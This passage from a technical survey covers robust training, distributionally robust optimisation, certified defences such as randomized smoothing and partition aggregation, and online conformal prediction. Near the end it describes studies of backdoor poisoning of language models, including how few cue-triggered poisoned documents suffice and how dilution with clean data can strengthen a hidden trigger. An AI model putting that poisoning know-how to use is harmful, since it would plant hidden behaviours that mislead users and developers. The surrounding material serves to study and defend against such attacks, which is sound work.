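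The analysis still requires that the algorithm remove less than a third of the total weight, and Oliveira and colleagues saw the same threshold in their experiments. Earlier work had shown that such methods can settle on a solution arbitrarily far from the best one above that threshold. The smaller errors in the lower rows of the table are also hard to reach in many dimensions. When the covariance is unknown, filtering and reweighting achieve only the σ√ε rate, even if the clean data have lighter tails. There is evidence that no efficient algorithm can do better without far more data or stronger assumptions.

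An engineer can use filtering in training by replacing the average of the examples' gradients (the directions in which each example would change the parameters) with a robust estimate of their mean. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that almost any efficient robust estimator of the mean works. The resulting guarantee covers how well the model fits the clean distribution, but not whether a particular prediction would stay the same if someone had altered the training data. Certifying that requires the defences against poisoning described in the next section.

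### Training for the worst distribution in a set

Filtering gives less weight to records that stand out, on the theory that they are probably wrong. In safety-critical work they may instead be the rare cases that matter most, such as the only photographs of a pedestrian in a wheelchair. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) usually does the opposite and gives high-loss cases more weight. Its objective is

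min over θ of max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[loss(θ; Z)],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, Z for a data point and 𝒬 for the ambiguity set, the same idea as in calibration under shift. Ordinary training is the special case in which 𝒬 contains only the distribution of the training data. If 𝒬 contains the distribution that the model meets in use, the expected loss there is at most the maximum over 𝒬.

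The ambiguity set is often a ball containing every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. The type of distance determines what can change. Divergence balls, such as those based on the χ² or Kullback–Leibler divergence, limit how much the weights of the existing records can change. They never include an input that is missing from the data, so if all the training photographs show daylight, all those in the worst case do too. Wasserstein balls limit how far the records can move, measured as the share of data moved multiplied by the distance. Moving 5% of the data by two units therefore counts the same as moving all of it by 0.1. These balls can include new inputs, but they require a meaningful distance between inputs, and the difference in pixel values may not be a meaningful distance between a day and a night photograph.

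In *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026) match the type of ball to the fault in the data. For outliers, they suggest a total variation ball with a radius that reflects the share of outliers. For a shifted distribution, they suggest a Wasserstein ball with a radius that reflects the size of the shift. For bounded measurement noise, they suggest a variant that limits how far each record can move.

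A maximum over infinitely many distributions looks impossible to compute, but it often has a simple dual form, in which a minimum over one or two numbers replaces the maximum. For the χ² ball, let the training losses ℓᵢ have mean ℓ̄ and standard deviation *s*. The adversary gives record *i* the weight wᵢ. The weights must average one, and the average of (wᵢ − 1)² must not exceed the budget *r*. The reweighted loss is

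ℓ̄ + average of (wᵢ − 1)(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄).

Now put a price λ > 0 on the budget. Since the unused budget is never negative, adding λ times that amount can only raise the total, so the worst case is at most

ℓ̄ + λr + average of [(wᵢ − 1)(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄) − λ(wᵢ − 1)²].

Whatever the weight, each term in the square brackets is at most (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)²/(4λ). The weights therefore disappear, leaving the bound ℓ̄ + λr + s²/(4λ). It is smallest at λ = s/(2√r), where

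worst-case loss ≤ ℓ̄ + √r·s.

The bound is exact if the weights that attain it, wᵢ = 1 + √r·(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)/s, are all nonnegative. Robust training then amounts to ordinary training with a penalty for losses that vary a lot between cases. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that most smooth divergences lead to the same penalty when the budget is small. They also point out that the original form is more practical to minimise, because the worst-case loss stays convex when the individual losses are convex, while minimising their mean plus a standard deviation can be NP-hard.

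Suppose a model has a loss of 0.02 on 95% of cases and 0.40 on the 5% that are hard. The average is 0.039 and the standard deviation is 0.083. With r = 0.25, the worst-case loss is 0.080, and the weights that produce it raise the share of hard cases from 5% to 16%.

With a Wasserstein ball of radius *r*, the penalty depends on how quickly the loss changes with the data. If moving a record by one unit changes its loss by at most L, then

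worst-case loss ≤ ℓ̄ + r·L.

For a linear model whose loss is absolute error, L is the size of the coefficient vector if only the inputs can move. The penalty is then a familiar form of regularisation, which discourages large parameters so that a model does not fit its training data too closely. Kuhn and colleagues warn that L is hard to compute in general, which limits the formula's usefulness for neural networks.

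An ambiguity set can also make training focus only on the worst cases. If the only limit is that no record's weight may exceed ten times its original value, the adversary puts all the weight on the tenth of records with the highest losses. The objective is then the conditional value at risk at 90%.

The radius is as hard to choose here as it was for calibration. If the ball is too large, the model is trained for implausible distributions and performs worse on likely ones. Wrong labels add to the problem, because a mislabelled example tends to have a high loss, and the adversary then gives it more weight. Kuhn and colleagues note that optimising for the *best* distribution in the set, instead of the worst, reproduces many of the estimators that statisticians use against outliers. An engineer cannot tell from the loss alone whether a record is an error or a rare danger, so someone has to check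 the record.

Additional data can make the ambiguity set smaller. Şen and colleagues consider a small community hospital that has few records but can obtain more from a large academic medical centre with different patients. Each source gives its own ambiguity set, and the hospital needs to prepare only for distributions that lie in both. With Wasserstein balls, however, known exact methods consider every combination of one record from each source. There are a million combinations for sources with 100 and 10,000 records, and ten billion if a third hospital contributes another 10,000. Şen and colleagues replace these methods with an approximation whose size grows only with the total number of records and which gives a conservative upper bound on the worst-case loss.

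### Protecting groups that the engineer can name

Group DRO makes the ambiguity set smaller by using knowledge of the subject. The engineer divides the training data into groups, and the set contains every mixture of those groups, in any proportions. The loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can never exceed the largest of them. The objective is therefore

min over θ of max over groups *g* of the average loss in group *g*.

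In the example with losses of 0.02 and 0.40, suppose the easy cases make up 95% of the data and the hard cases 5%. The average loss is 0.039, but the worst group's loss is 0.40. A second model with losses of 0.05 on the easy cases and 0.10 on the hard ones has an average loss of 0.0525, so ordinary training selects the first model, while group DRO selects the second. If the hard cases grow to half the population, the first model's average loss rises to 0.21 and the second's to only 0.075. The second model has the lower average loss once the hard cases exceed about 9% of the population.

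A χ² ball would need a budget of 19 to include a population made up entirely of the smaller group. A ball that large would also include populations made up of any other 5% of the cases, such as mislabelled ones. Naming the groups lets training prepare for much larger shifts between them without preparing for every other shift of the same size.

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by which medical tests their doctors ordered. The group sizes in the training data reflect doctors' past testing habits, which may change. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups questions by difficulty, so that frequent or easy ones don't dominate a language model's training.

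*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reported the experiments that made the method well known. In each of the three tasks, a misleading clue usually pointed to the right answer. In Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, water birds mostly appeared over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed one over land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the model had to recognise blond hair, and fewer than 1% of the training images showed blond men. In MultiNLI, the model had to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" were a clue to contradiction.

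The table gives the accuracy on new data in the worst group.

| Training | Waterbirds: ordinary | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: ordinary | CelebA: group DRO | MultiNLI: ordinary | MultiNLI: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Stopping early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

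With standard settings, group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. The networks were large enough to fit almost every training example, so the loss was close to zero in all groups and group DRO had no high-loss group to prioritise. The poor results appeared only on new data, because a network can memorise the 56 training photographs of water birds over land without learning to recognise such birds.

Strong regularisation prevented this. Sagawa and colleagues increased the usual penalty on large parameters 10,000-fold for Waterbirds and 1,000-fold for CelebA, or stopped training early. The network could then no longer fit every training example, and ordinary training lost accuracy on the small groups while group DRO protected them. Between the two methods' best results, worst-group accuracy was higher with group DRO by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. With early stopping,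 group DRO lowered average accuracy by one to three points.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, although the trained model does not use these labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this as a practical drawback, since such labels are often unavailable, and repeats the warning that large networks can overfit the small groups. A low training loss in the worst group therefore does not guarantee good performance on new data. The engineer still has to test each group on held-out cases, and a group with few training examples usually has few test cases as well.

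Recent work on language models gives some evidence for group DRO. When *STaR-DRO* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B to produce structured outputs, standard group DRO gave a lower validation loss than ordinary fine-tuning. A modified version, which changes the group weights more selectively and caps them, cut the average loss per group by a further 34.4%. This improvement was spread over nearly all groups, so it did not come from moving errors from one group to another, though a lower loss does not always mean fewer serious mistakes.

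### Domains missing from the training data

Group DRO helps less when the model is applied to a group that was not in the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, including group DRO, on seven collections of images. Each collection had several domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The researchers trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out, using 45,900 networks in total.

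When the researchers chose settings using held-out data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0%, group DRO 65.5% and the best method 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three ways of choosing settings. Most of group DRO's deficit came from one collection, DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% and ordinary training scored 41.2%. On the other six collections, group DRO averaged 70.9% and ordinary training 71.3%.

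These results are consistent with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who tested on the groups they had trained on. Sketches are not a mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons, so they lie outside group DRO's ambiguity set and its guarantees do not cover them. Each of the other specialised methods relies on its own assumption about what stays the same between domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call these assumptions untestable. The assumption behind ordinary training, that new data resemble the old, is also untestable.

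The choice of settings also depends on such assumptions. Holding out some data from each training domain makes sense if the new domain is similar to the training domains. Leaving out one whole domain at a time makes sense if the new domain is like a random draw from the same population of domains. Choosing settings with labelled data from the test domain raised accuracy by about two points, but an engineer preparing for an unknown domain has no such data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their ordinary training did better than earlier published versions because they used a larger network, randomly altered copies of the training images and careful tuning.

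Large pretrained models have since raised accuracy much more than the specialised methods did. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained linear classifiers on image features from CLIP, which learned from captioned images, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. On PACS, the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training on the pooled domains averaged 95.0% to 98.6% accuracy with three versions of CLIP and 87.6% to 96.1% with three sizes of DINOv2. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached 85.7% with ordinary training and 86.0% with the best specialised method. The set-ups differ, but the gap is far larger than any difference between methods in their 2020 comparison.

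Specialised methods still add a little. Giving the classifier domain information usually improved the 2025 results, especially for mid-sized models, but the largest models gained little or nothing. In *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025), a variant of ordinary training with CLIP averaged 77.0% on three benchmarks, and adding a specialised method raised this to 78.1%. Neither gain comes from group DRO, so both are only indirect evidence about it. They suggest that the 2020 finding still roughly holds for unfamiliar image domains, where a good pretrained model matters more than the choice of training objective.

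Part of the reason may be that the web contains many cartoons and sketches, so these domains are no longer unfamiliar. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied the domains in CLIP's training data and found that domain diversity was critical to performance on new domains. CLIP still failed on some domains, and including a domain in training did not always help it recognise new kinds of object in that domain. High scores on cartoons are therefore weak evidence of performance on images from a new type of medical scanner, which may resemble nothing in the pretraining data.

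## Certificates against tampered training data and inputs

A certificate guarantees that a single prediction will stay the same as long as an attacker alters the input or the training data by no more than a specified limit. Robust training instead protects a model's average performance.

Two widely used certificates are based on voting. In one, a model classifies many altered copies of the input. In the other, many models trained on different parts of the data classify the same input. Both methods output the most common prediction. If an attacker with limited means can't change enough votes to overturn the winner's lead, the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same. Counting votes requires no knowledge of how a model works, so the model can be a black box.

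### Adding noise to the input

An attacker can often fool an image classifier with changes too small for people to see. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that most defences that relied on special training later failed against stronger attacks, and presents a method that comes with a proof of robustness.

1. Choose a noise level σ. Make noisy copies of the image by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
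2. Classify 100 copies and note the most common class.
3. Classify another 100,000 copies and count how often that class comes up. The Clopper–Pearson bound turns the count into a lower limit *p* on the probability of the class.
4. If *p* is above one half, return the class and the radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function, gives the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share *p* of a Gaussian distribution lies. The majority class stays the same for every image whose Euclidean distance from the original is less than R. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which are scaled from zero to one. A distance of 1.0 is enough to change a single value from one end of the scale to the other, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

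The proof uses the fact that an alteration shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of the original cloud "pedestrian". The shift removes the most votes for that label if the class boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to the shift. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, such a boundary lies 1.28σ from the image. After a shift of length *r*, a share Φ(1.28 − r/σ) of the copies still gets the label, and this share falls to one half at r = 1.28σ. Cohen and colleagues show that no other classifier that starts at 90% can lose more votes for a shift of the same length. They also show that 1.28σ is the largest radius that can be certified from the votes alone, because a classifier with the flat boundary would produce the same votes and fail just beyond that radius.

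The certificate needs no assumption about where the image came from. The vote count requires i.i.d. samples, but the engineer generates these samples by drawing random noise. The 99.9% confidence level that researchers normally use therefore accounts only for the chance that the noise draws were unrepresentative.

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ. A million unanimous copies would raise it only to 4.3σ. With σ = 0.25, 100,000 copies cannot certify a radius of 1.0. Larger radii therefore require more noise, which makes images harder to recognise. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered images was 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0.

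Choosing σ separately for each image would help, but an attacker might then alter the image so that the system chooses a different σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed model to choose σ and certifies that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two certificates' chances of error add up. This takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

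### How much smoothing can certify

Certified accuracy at radius *r* is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least *r*. The table gives results on ImageNet.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Lei and colleagues, 2025 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 51% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 33% | 40% |
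| 3.0 | 12% | – | 29% |

Much of the progress came from removing the noise before classifying. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) did this with a diffusion model, a network that generates images, and reached 71% at a radius of 0.5 without training anything. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) also trained the classifier on images that the diffusion model had cleaned badly. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) combined cleaning and classifying in one network, which took 101 seconds per image.

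The ranking is uncertain. Hedayatnia and colleagues ran certification on only 100 images, so the 95% interval around their 74% runs from about 64% to 82%. Results also depend on the classifier. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists 67% and 42% for an older method, DensePure, and its other rows match published results for radii of 1.0 and 2.0. When Lei and colleagues ran DensePure with a classifier they chose, they got 38% and 18%, and each image took 52 minutes.

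*RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures with the original method, or more than 100 GPU-seconds each. A car cannot wait that long for a certificate. It could instead use a prediction from 100 noisy copies of an image, which took 0.15 seconds in 2019, and rely on the certified accuracy measured beforehand. But that accuracy was measured on test images, so relying on it for new images again requires assuming that they resemble the test images.

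A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. If 99% of images show no pedestrian, a classifier that always answers "no pedestrian" has a certified accuracy of 99% at every radius. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) warns of this loophole and recommends reporting ordinary accuracy as well. In this example that would also be 99%, so an engineer needs the results for each class. An attacker can also do harm without changing the answer. Cohen and colleagues note that a change just inside the certified radius can bring the vote so close to a tie that the system abstains, which is dangerous if abstaining means braking on a motorway.

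Engineers can avoid the sampling if they don't have to treat the network as a black box. If they know the maximum rate at which its outputs can change, called its Lipschitz constant, a single run gives a deterministic certificate. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that this constant is unknown for most trained networks, and that the simple estimate, the product of the layers' constants, is usually so high that the certified radius is tiny. The network therefore has to be designed for this kind of certificate. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such designs to between one and two billion parameters.

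### Splitting the training data

Poisoning means tampering with training data to change a model's later behaviour. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) certifies predictions against it as follows.

1. Assign every training example to one of *k* parts with a hash, a fixed rule that computes a number from the example's own content.
2. Train one model on each part, with a fixed order and fixed random seeds, so that the same part always produces the same model.
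3. Let the *k* models vote on each new input.

Adding or removing an example changes one part and therefore at most one vote. The hash is essential because, if the assignment depended on an example's place in the list, inserting one example at the top could move every other example to a different part.

A changed vote can take one from the leader and give one to the runner-up, so it reduces the lead by at most two. Suppose 50 models vote on a traffic sign, with 31 for "stop", 12 for "speed limit" and 7 for other signs, which gives "stop" a lead of 19. If nine votes moved from "stop" to "speed limit", "stop" would still win by 22 to 21, so inserting or deleting up to nine training examples cannot change the prediction. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so the prediction is also certain to stay the same if up to four examples are altered.

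The proof involves no probability and assumes nothing about how the data arose. The method therefore also works when data points depend on each other, and *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends it to networks of linked records. If the engineer's data already contain up to nine planted examples, the certificate shows that the prediction would have been the same without them.

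The drawback is that each model sees only a small share of the data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions that half the test images can withstand and still be labeled correctly.

| Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
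|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | – |

Ordinary networks trained on all the images exceed 90% accuracy, so tolerating nine changed examples in 50,000 lowers accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Since *k* models can certify at most k/2 changes, a higher tolerance requires splitting the data into more parts, but here doing so weakened the models so much that the tolerance fell. Splitting does less harm on easier tasks. On handwritten digits, 3,000 models trained on about 20 images each still reached 93% accuracy, and predictions for half the test images withstood 509 changes to the training data.

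*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the maximum number of poisoned examples any method can tolerate is roughly the dataset size divided by the number of examples needed to learn the task. If that is right, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and making learners more data-efficient would improve security more than refining how their votes are combined.

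### The attacker's limit is an assumption

Both methods replace assumptions about data with an assumption about an attacker, which is harder to check. An engineer can compare calibration data with data seen in use, but past attacks are weak evidence of what the next attacker will do.

The assumption about what attackers can change can matter as much as the shape of the distribution did for the distance sensor. If attackers can change labels but not images, every model can learn from all the images and use labels only from its own part of the training data. With 1,000 parts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 then rises from 45% to 89%, and the predictions for half the test images withstand 392 changed labels. An engineer who uses this version has to show that nobody can insert or alter an image.

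The limit can also apply to the number of dishonest suppliers instead of the number of tampered examples, however much data each supplier contributes. This works by hashing an example's supplier instead of its content, so that all of a supplier's data go into the same part. The method needs reliable records of who supplied what, and the guarantee fails if one attacker can pose as many suppliers.

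Certificates for inputs cover changes up to a set distance, and many realistic changes are large by that measure. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Brightening all of them by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, moves the picture by 1.5. A sticker that covers 1% of the picture and changes each value there by half the scale moves it by 19, far beyond any radius in the table. Rotating a sign slightly or casting a shadow on it can have a similar effect. But some small changes should alter the answer. Erasing a black decimal point one pixel wide moves an image of a prescription by at most 1.7, so a system certified to a radius of 2.0 would have to give the same dose with or without it.

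One response is to certify against specified changes, as *TSS* (2020) does by applying smoothing to image transformations. The engineer has to list the transformations, and an attacker may use one that is not on the list.

Smoothing gives particularly weak guarantees when the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately. If an attacker may change each of *d* values by up to ε, the total Euclidean distance can reach ε√d. For an ImageNet picture, √d is 388, so a radius of 0.5 covers changes of only a third of one step (1/255) per value, and a radius of 3.0 covers slightly less than two steps. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) nevertheless reports that converting Euclidean certificates in this way can give the best per-pixel certificates available.

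Other kinds of noise may not solve the problem. Levine and Feizi cite three papers from 2020 on how smoothing scales with dimension, and Blum and colleagues say in the title of one that smoothing "might be unable" to certify per-pixel limits for high-dimensional images. Cohen and colleagues' partial answer is that people and models can still recognise a high-resolution image under stronger noise, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. That does not help when the classification depends on fine detail, such as a hairline fracture.

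### Certificates for text

Sentences have no natural Euclidean distance, so certificates for text usually limit the number of edits. *AdaptDel* (2025) is one of several methods that randomly delete parts of the text, instead of adding noise, and take a vote among the predictions for the shortened copies. An edit limit suits deliberate misspellings better than changes in meaning, because a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning, while adding "not" to a medical instruction can reverse its meaning with a single edit.

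Certifying generated text is harder than certifying a label because a language model chooses each token based on the ones before it. A certificate for the tenth token is therefore useful only if an attacker cannot change any of the first nine. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) addresses this problem for poisoned training data with two guarantees. Stability means that no token in a passage can change. Validity means that an attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output, though harmless wording may vary.

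An output can remain valid under an attack strong enough to change it. Suppose 100 models vote on an AI agent's next action, with 60 votes for the right action, 31 for a harmless alternative and 9 for a dangerous one. An attacker must change at least 15 votes to make the alternative win, so the choice is stable against 14 changed votes. Making the dangerous action win takes at least 26 changed votes, so the chosen action remains valid, meaning not dangerous, against 25.

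Ghitu and Wicker used voting among many models to certify the validity of agents' tool calls against attackers who modify up to 0.5% of the dataset. In tests with actual attacks, voting also cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The method is slow because many models have to run for every answer. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee. The certificate covers only the data used after pretraining, so the engineer still has to trust the pretrained model that all the voting models share.

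### Why a tolerated fraction can mislead

An attacker may need about as many poisoned documents to compromise a large language model as a small one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain cue appeared. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning. Researchers often state tolerance to poisoning as a fraction of the data, as in Huber's contamination model. This makes large datasets look safer than these results suggest, because an attacker would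 need more documents to reach the same fraction.

The experiments covered only a few behaviours and models far smaller than today's largest, so 250 documents is not a universal threshold, and 100 might be enough for another behaviour. But they show that a falling share of bad data is not evidence of safety. A defence proven to tolerate 0.1% of the largest dataset would cover about 155,000 such documents, but that proof is hard to get for a useful model. To certify a pretraining run against 250 inserted documents, partition aggregation would need at least 500 models, even with a unanimous vote. Each model would train on 520 million of the 260 billion tokens. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for the full dataset.

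Robust training tolerates a fraction of tampered training data only in a weaker sense. A backdoor's cue hardly ever occurs in clean data, so a model can have a low average loss on clean data and still misbehave every time the cue appears.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that diluting poisoned data can make it more effective. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on 5,000 poisoned examples, which had a cue in the prompt and were associated with a harmless trait, answering in German. The model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, it answered in German to 72% of prompts with the cue and to none without it. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate was zero when all the data were clean or all were poisoned, and it peaked at 59% when 30% were poisoned. Training for longer on the poisoned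 examples alone did not have this effect.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples alone do not show whether the trait belongs to the task or to the cue, because the task and the cue always occur together. Clean examples of the task without the cue remove this ambiguity. The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. In one experiment, mixing in clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers in the presence of the cue from 7% to 16%. All the language models were small, and the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

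A fraction that looked harmless in an experiment therefore does not show that smaller fractions are safe. If an engineer tests a suspect dataset on its own, finds no effect and then dilutes it with clean data, the mixture may cause the behaviour that the test was meant to rule out. A proven worst-case bound for every contamination up to 5% avoids this problem because it covers the most harmful mixture at each smaller share. Partition certificates are valid only for the dataset on which the engineer computed them. Adding clean examples changes the models and their votes, so the engineer has to retrain the affected models and recount the votes.

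## Guarantees and alarms for systems running over time

Certificates against tampering hold only if the attacker's changes stay within a set limit. A system that receives the right answer soon after each prediction can have a guarantee without any such limit. This guarantee holds for every sequence of data, even one that an opponent chooses, but only on average over time. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) explains that nothing stronger is possible because, if the data are completely arbitrary, a set must contain practically every answer to be sure of containing the next one.

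### Adjusting the error level after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaces the fixed risk tolerance α with a working error level αₜ that changes from round to round. Let errₜ be one if the set in round *t* missed the right answer and zero otherwise. The next level is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

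where γ is the step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

At a level of zero or below, the set contains every answer and cannot miss, so the level rises again. At one or above, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. No step is larger than γ, and the level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

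αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ(αT − number of misses), with *t* = T.

Since the left side is limited, the number of misses can never be far from αT. Dividing by γT gives the bound

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT).

With a step of 0.01, a starting level of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.91/100, so the average error is within about 0.9 percentage points of the target. The proof uses no probability and works for any model. The same sum shows that the number of misses is between 909 and 1,011, at most 11 more than the intended 1,000, so most of the margin allows for too few misses.

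Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility, with a step of 0.005. They measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days, about two years. The adaptive method performed well on all 12 stocks. They selected four of these because a fixed level clearly failed on them, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On those four, the adaptive method's coverage varied no more than it would if misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 10%.

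### How little a long-run average promises

*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes how a predictor can cheat by returning every possible answer in nine rounds out of ten and no answer in the tenth. Its coverage is then 90% on any data, although its prediction sets contain no information.

Adaptive conformal inference becomes this rule if an opponent always puts the answer outside any finite interval. Each miss pushes the level below zero, the next nine sets contain everything, and then the level is high enough for another miss. Misses can also cluster. From a level of 0.1, the method can miss 12 times in a row. If it instead hits 900 times in a row, the level rises to one, and the next 112 sets can all miss.

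Bastani and colleagues exclude the cheating rule by requiring the target coverage among all rounds in which the method used roughly the same threshold. The rule fails because its full sets always contain the true answer and its empty sets never do. Their method also gives the target coverage within each group of inputs that the user specifies, even if the groups overlap. For a threshold and group that occur together in *n* rounds, the deviation from the target shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so the guarantee is weak for rare combinations.

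Another refinement limits regret, the difference between the method's total loss and that of the best fixed threshold in hindsight, using the asymmetric loss from quantile regression. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) applies this standard to the cheating rule. If the correct interval radius is always D/2, where D is the maximum radius, the rule has an average loss of 0.09D per round at α = 10%, while the best fixed radius has zero loss.

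Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, object that a single fixed threshold is a poor standard when the distribution keeps changing. They instead add up how far each round's coverage, given the past data, is from the target. Their algorithm updates its calibration set when it detects a drift, and for scores trained on separate data it comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible total. But they have to assume that the data points are independent.

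### The cost of keeping the average exact

Angelopoulos and colleagues analyse a version of the method that adjusts the score threshold directly. They prove that with a constant step size, the coverage of the next set keeps swinging between values near zero and values near 100%, even when the data are i.i.d. If the steps shrink slightly faster than 1/√t, coverage settles at the target, provided that the distribution of the scores settles too. But the long-run bound then tightens more slowly.

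Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, found when these aims start to conflict. A method with exactly 90% coverage in every round still has a random number of misses, with a standard deviation of 30 over 10,000 rounds. To keep the count much closer to 1,000, a method has to use sets that are too small after a run of few misses and too large after a run of many. They prove that the aims don't conflict if the permitted gap between average coverage over T rounds and the target shrinks no faster than 1/√T. A single algorithm can then stay within the limit on every sequence and match split conformal prediction on i.i.d. data, up to a constant factor. It uses split conformal prediction and overrides it only when necessary to stay within the limit. If the permitted gap shrinks faster, every algorithm has less accurate coverage from round to round.

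Some users need a limit on misses that holds at every moment. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, considers an inspection line that can make one correction for every ten parts and cannot use later corrections early. The number of misses after t parts must then never exceed αt, rounded down, so at α = 10% the first nine prediction sets must all contain the correct answer. This is possible when predicting from a list of faults but useless when predicting a distance, since the first nine intervals would be infinite. Even if the engineer knows the distribution exactly, the total extra set size keeps growing. Under certain regularity conditions, the smallest achievable total grows like ln T if only the total at a known final time matters, and like T^(1/3) if the expected total has to stay low throughout.

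### Late feedback and catastrophic misses

All these methods depend on learning the right answer promptly. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that if the answer arrives τ rounds late, the updates split into τ interleaved sequences. With a ten-round delay, each sequence makes only 1,000 updates in 10,000 rounds, and the margin grows from 0.9 to 9.1 percentage points. The paper's simulations suggest that the effect of a delay depends on the ratio of its length to the time over which past errors remain informative. A ten-round delay matters a lot if errors are related for only a few rounds, and much less if they are related for hundreds. This ratio predicted performance well when each error carried over partly into the next, but less well for other kinds of dependence.

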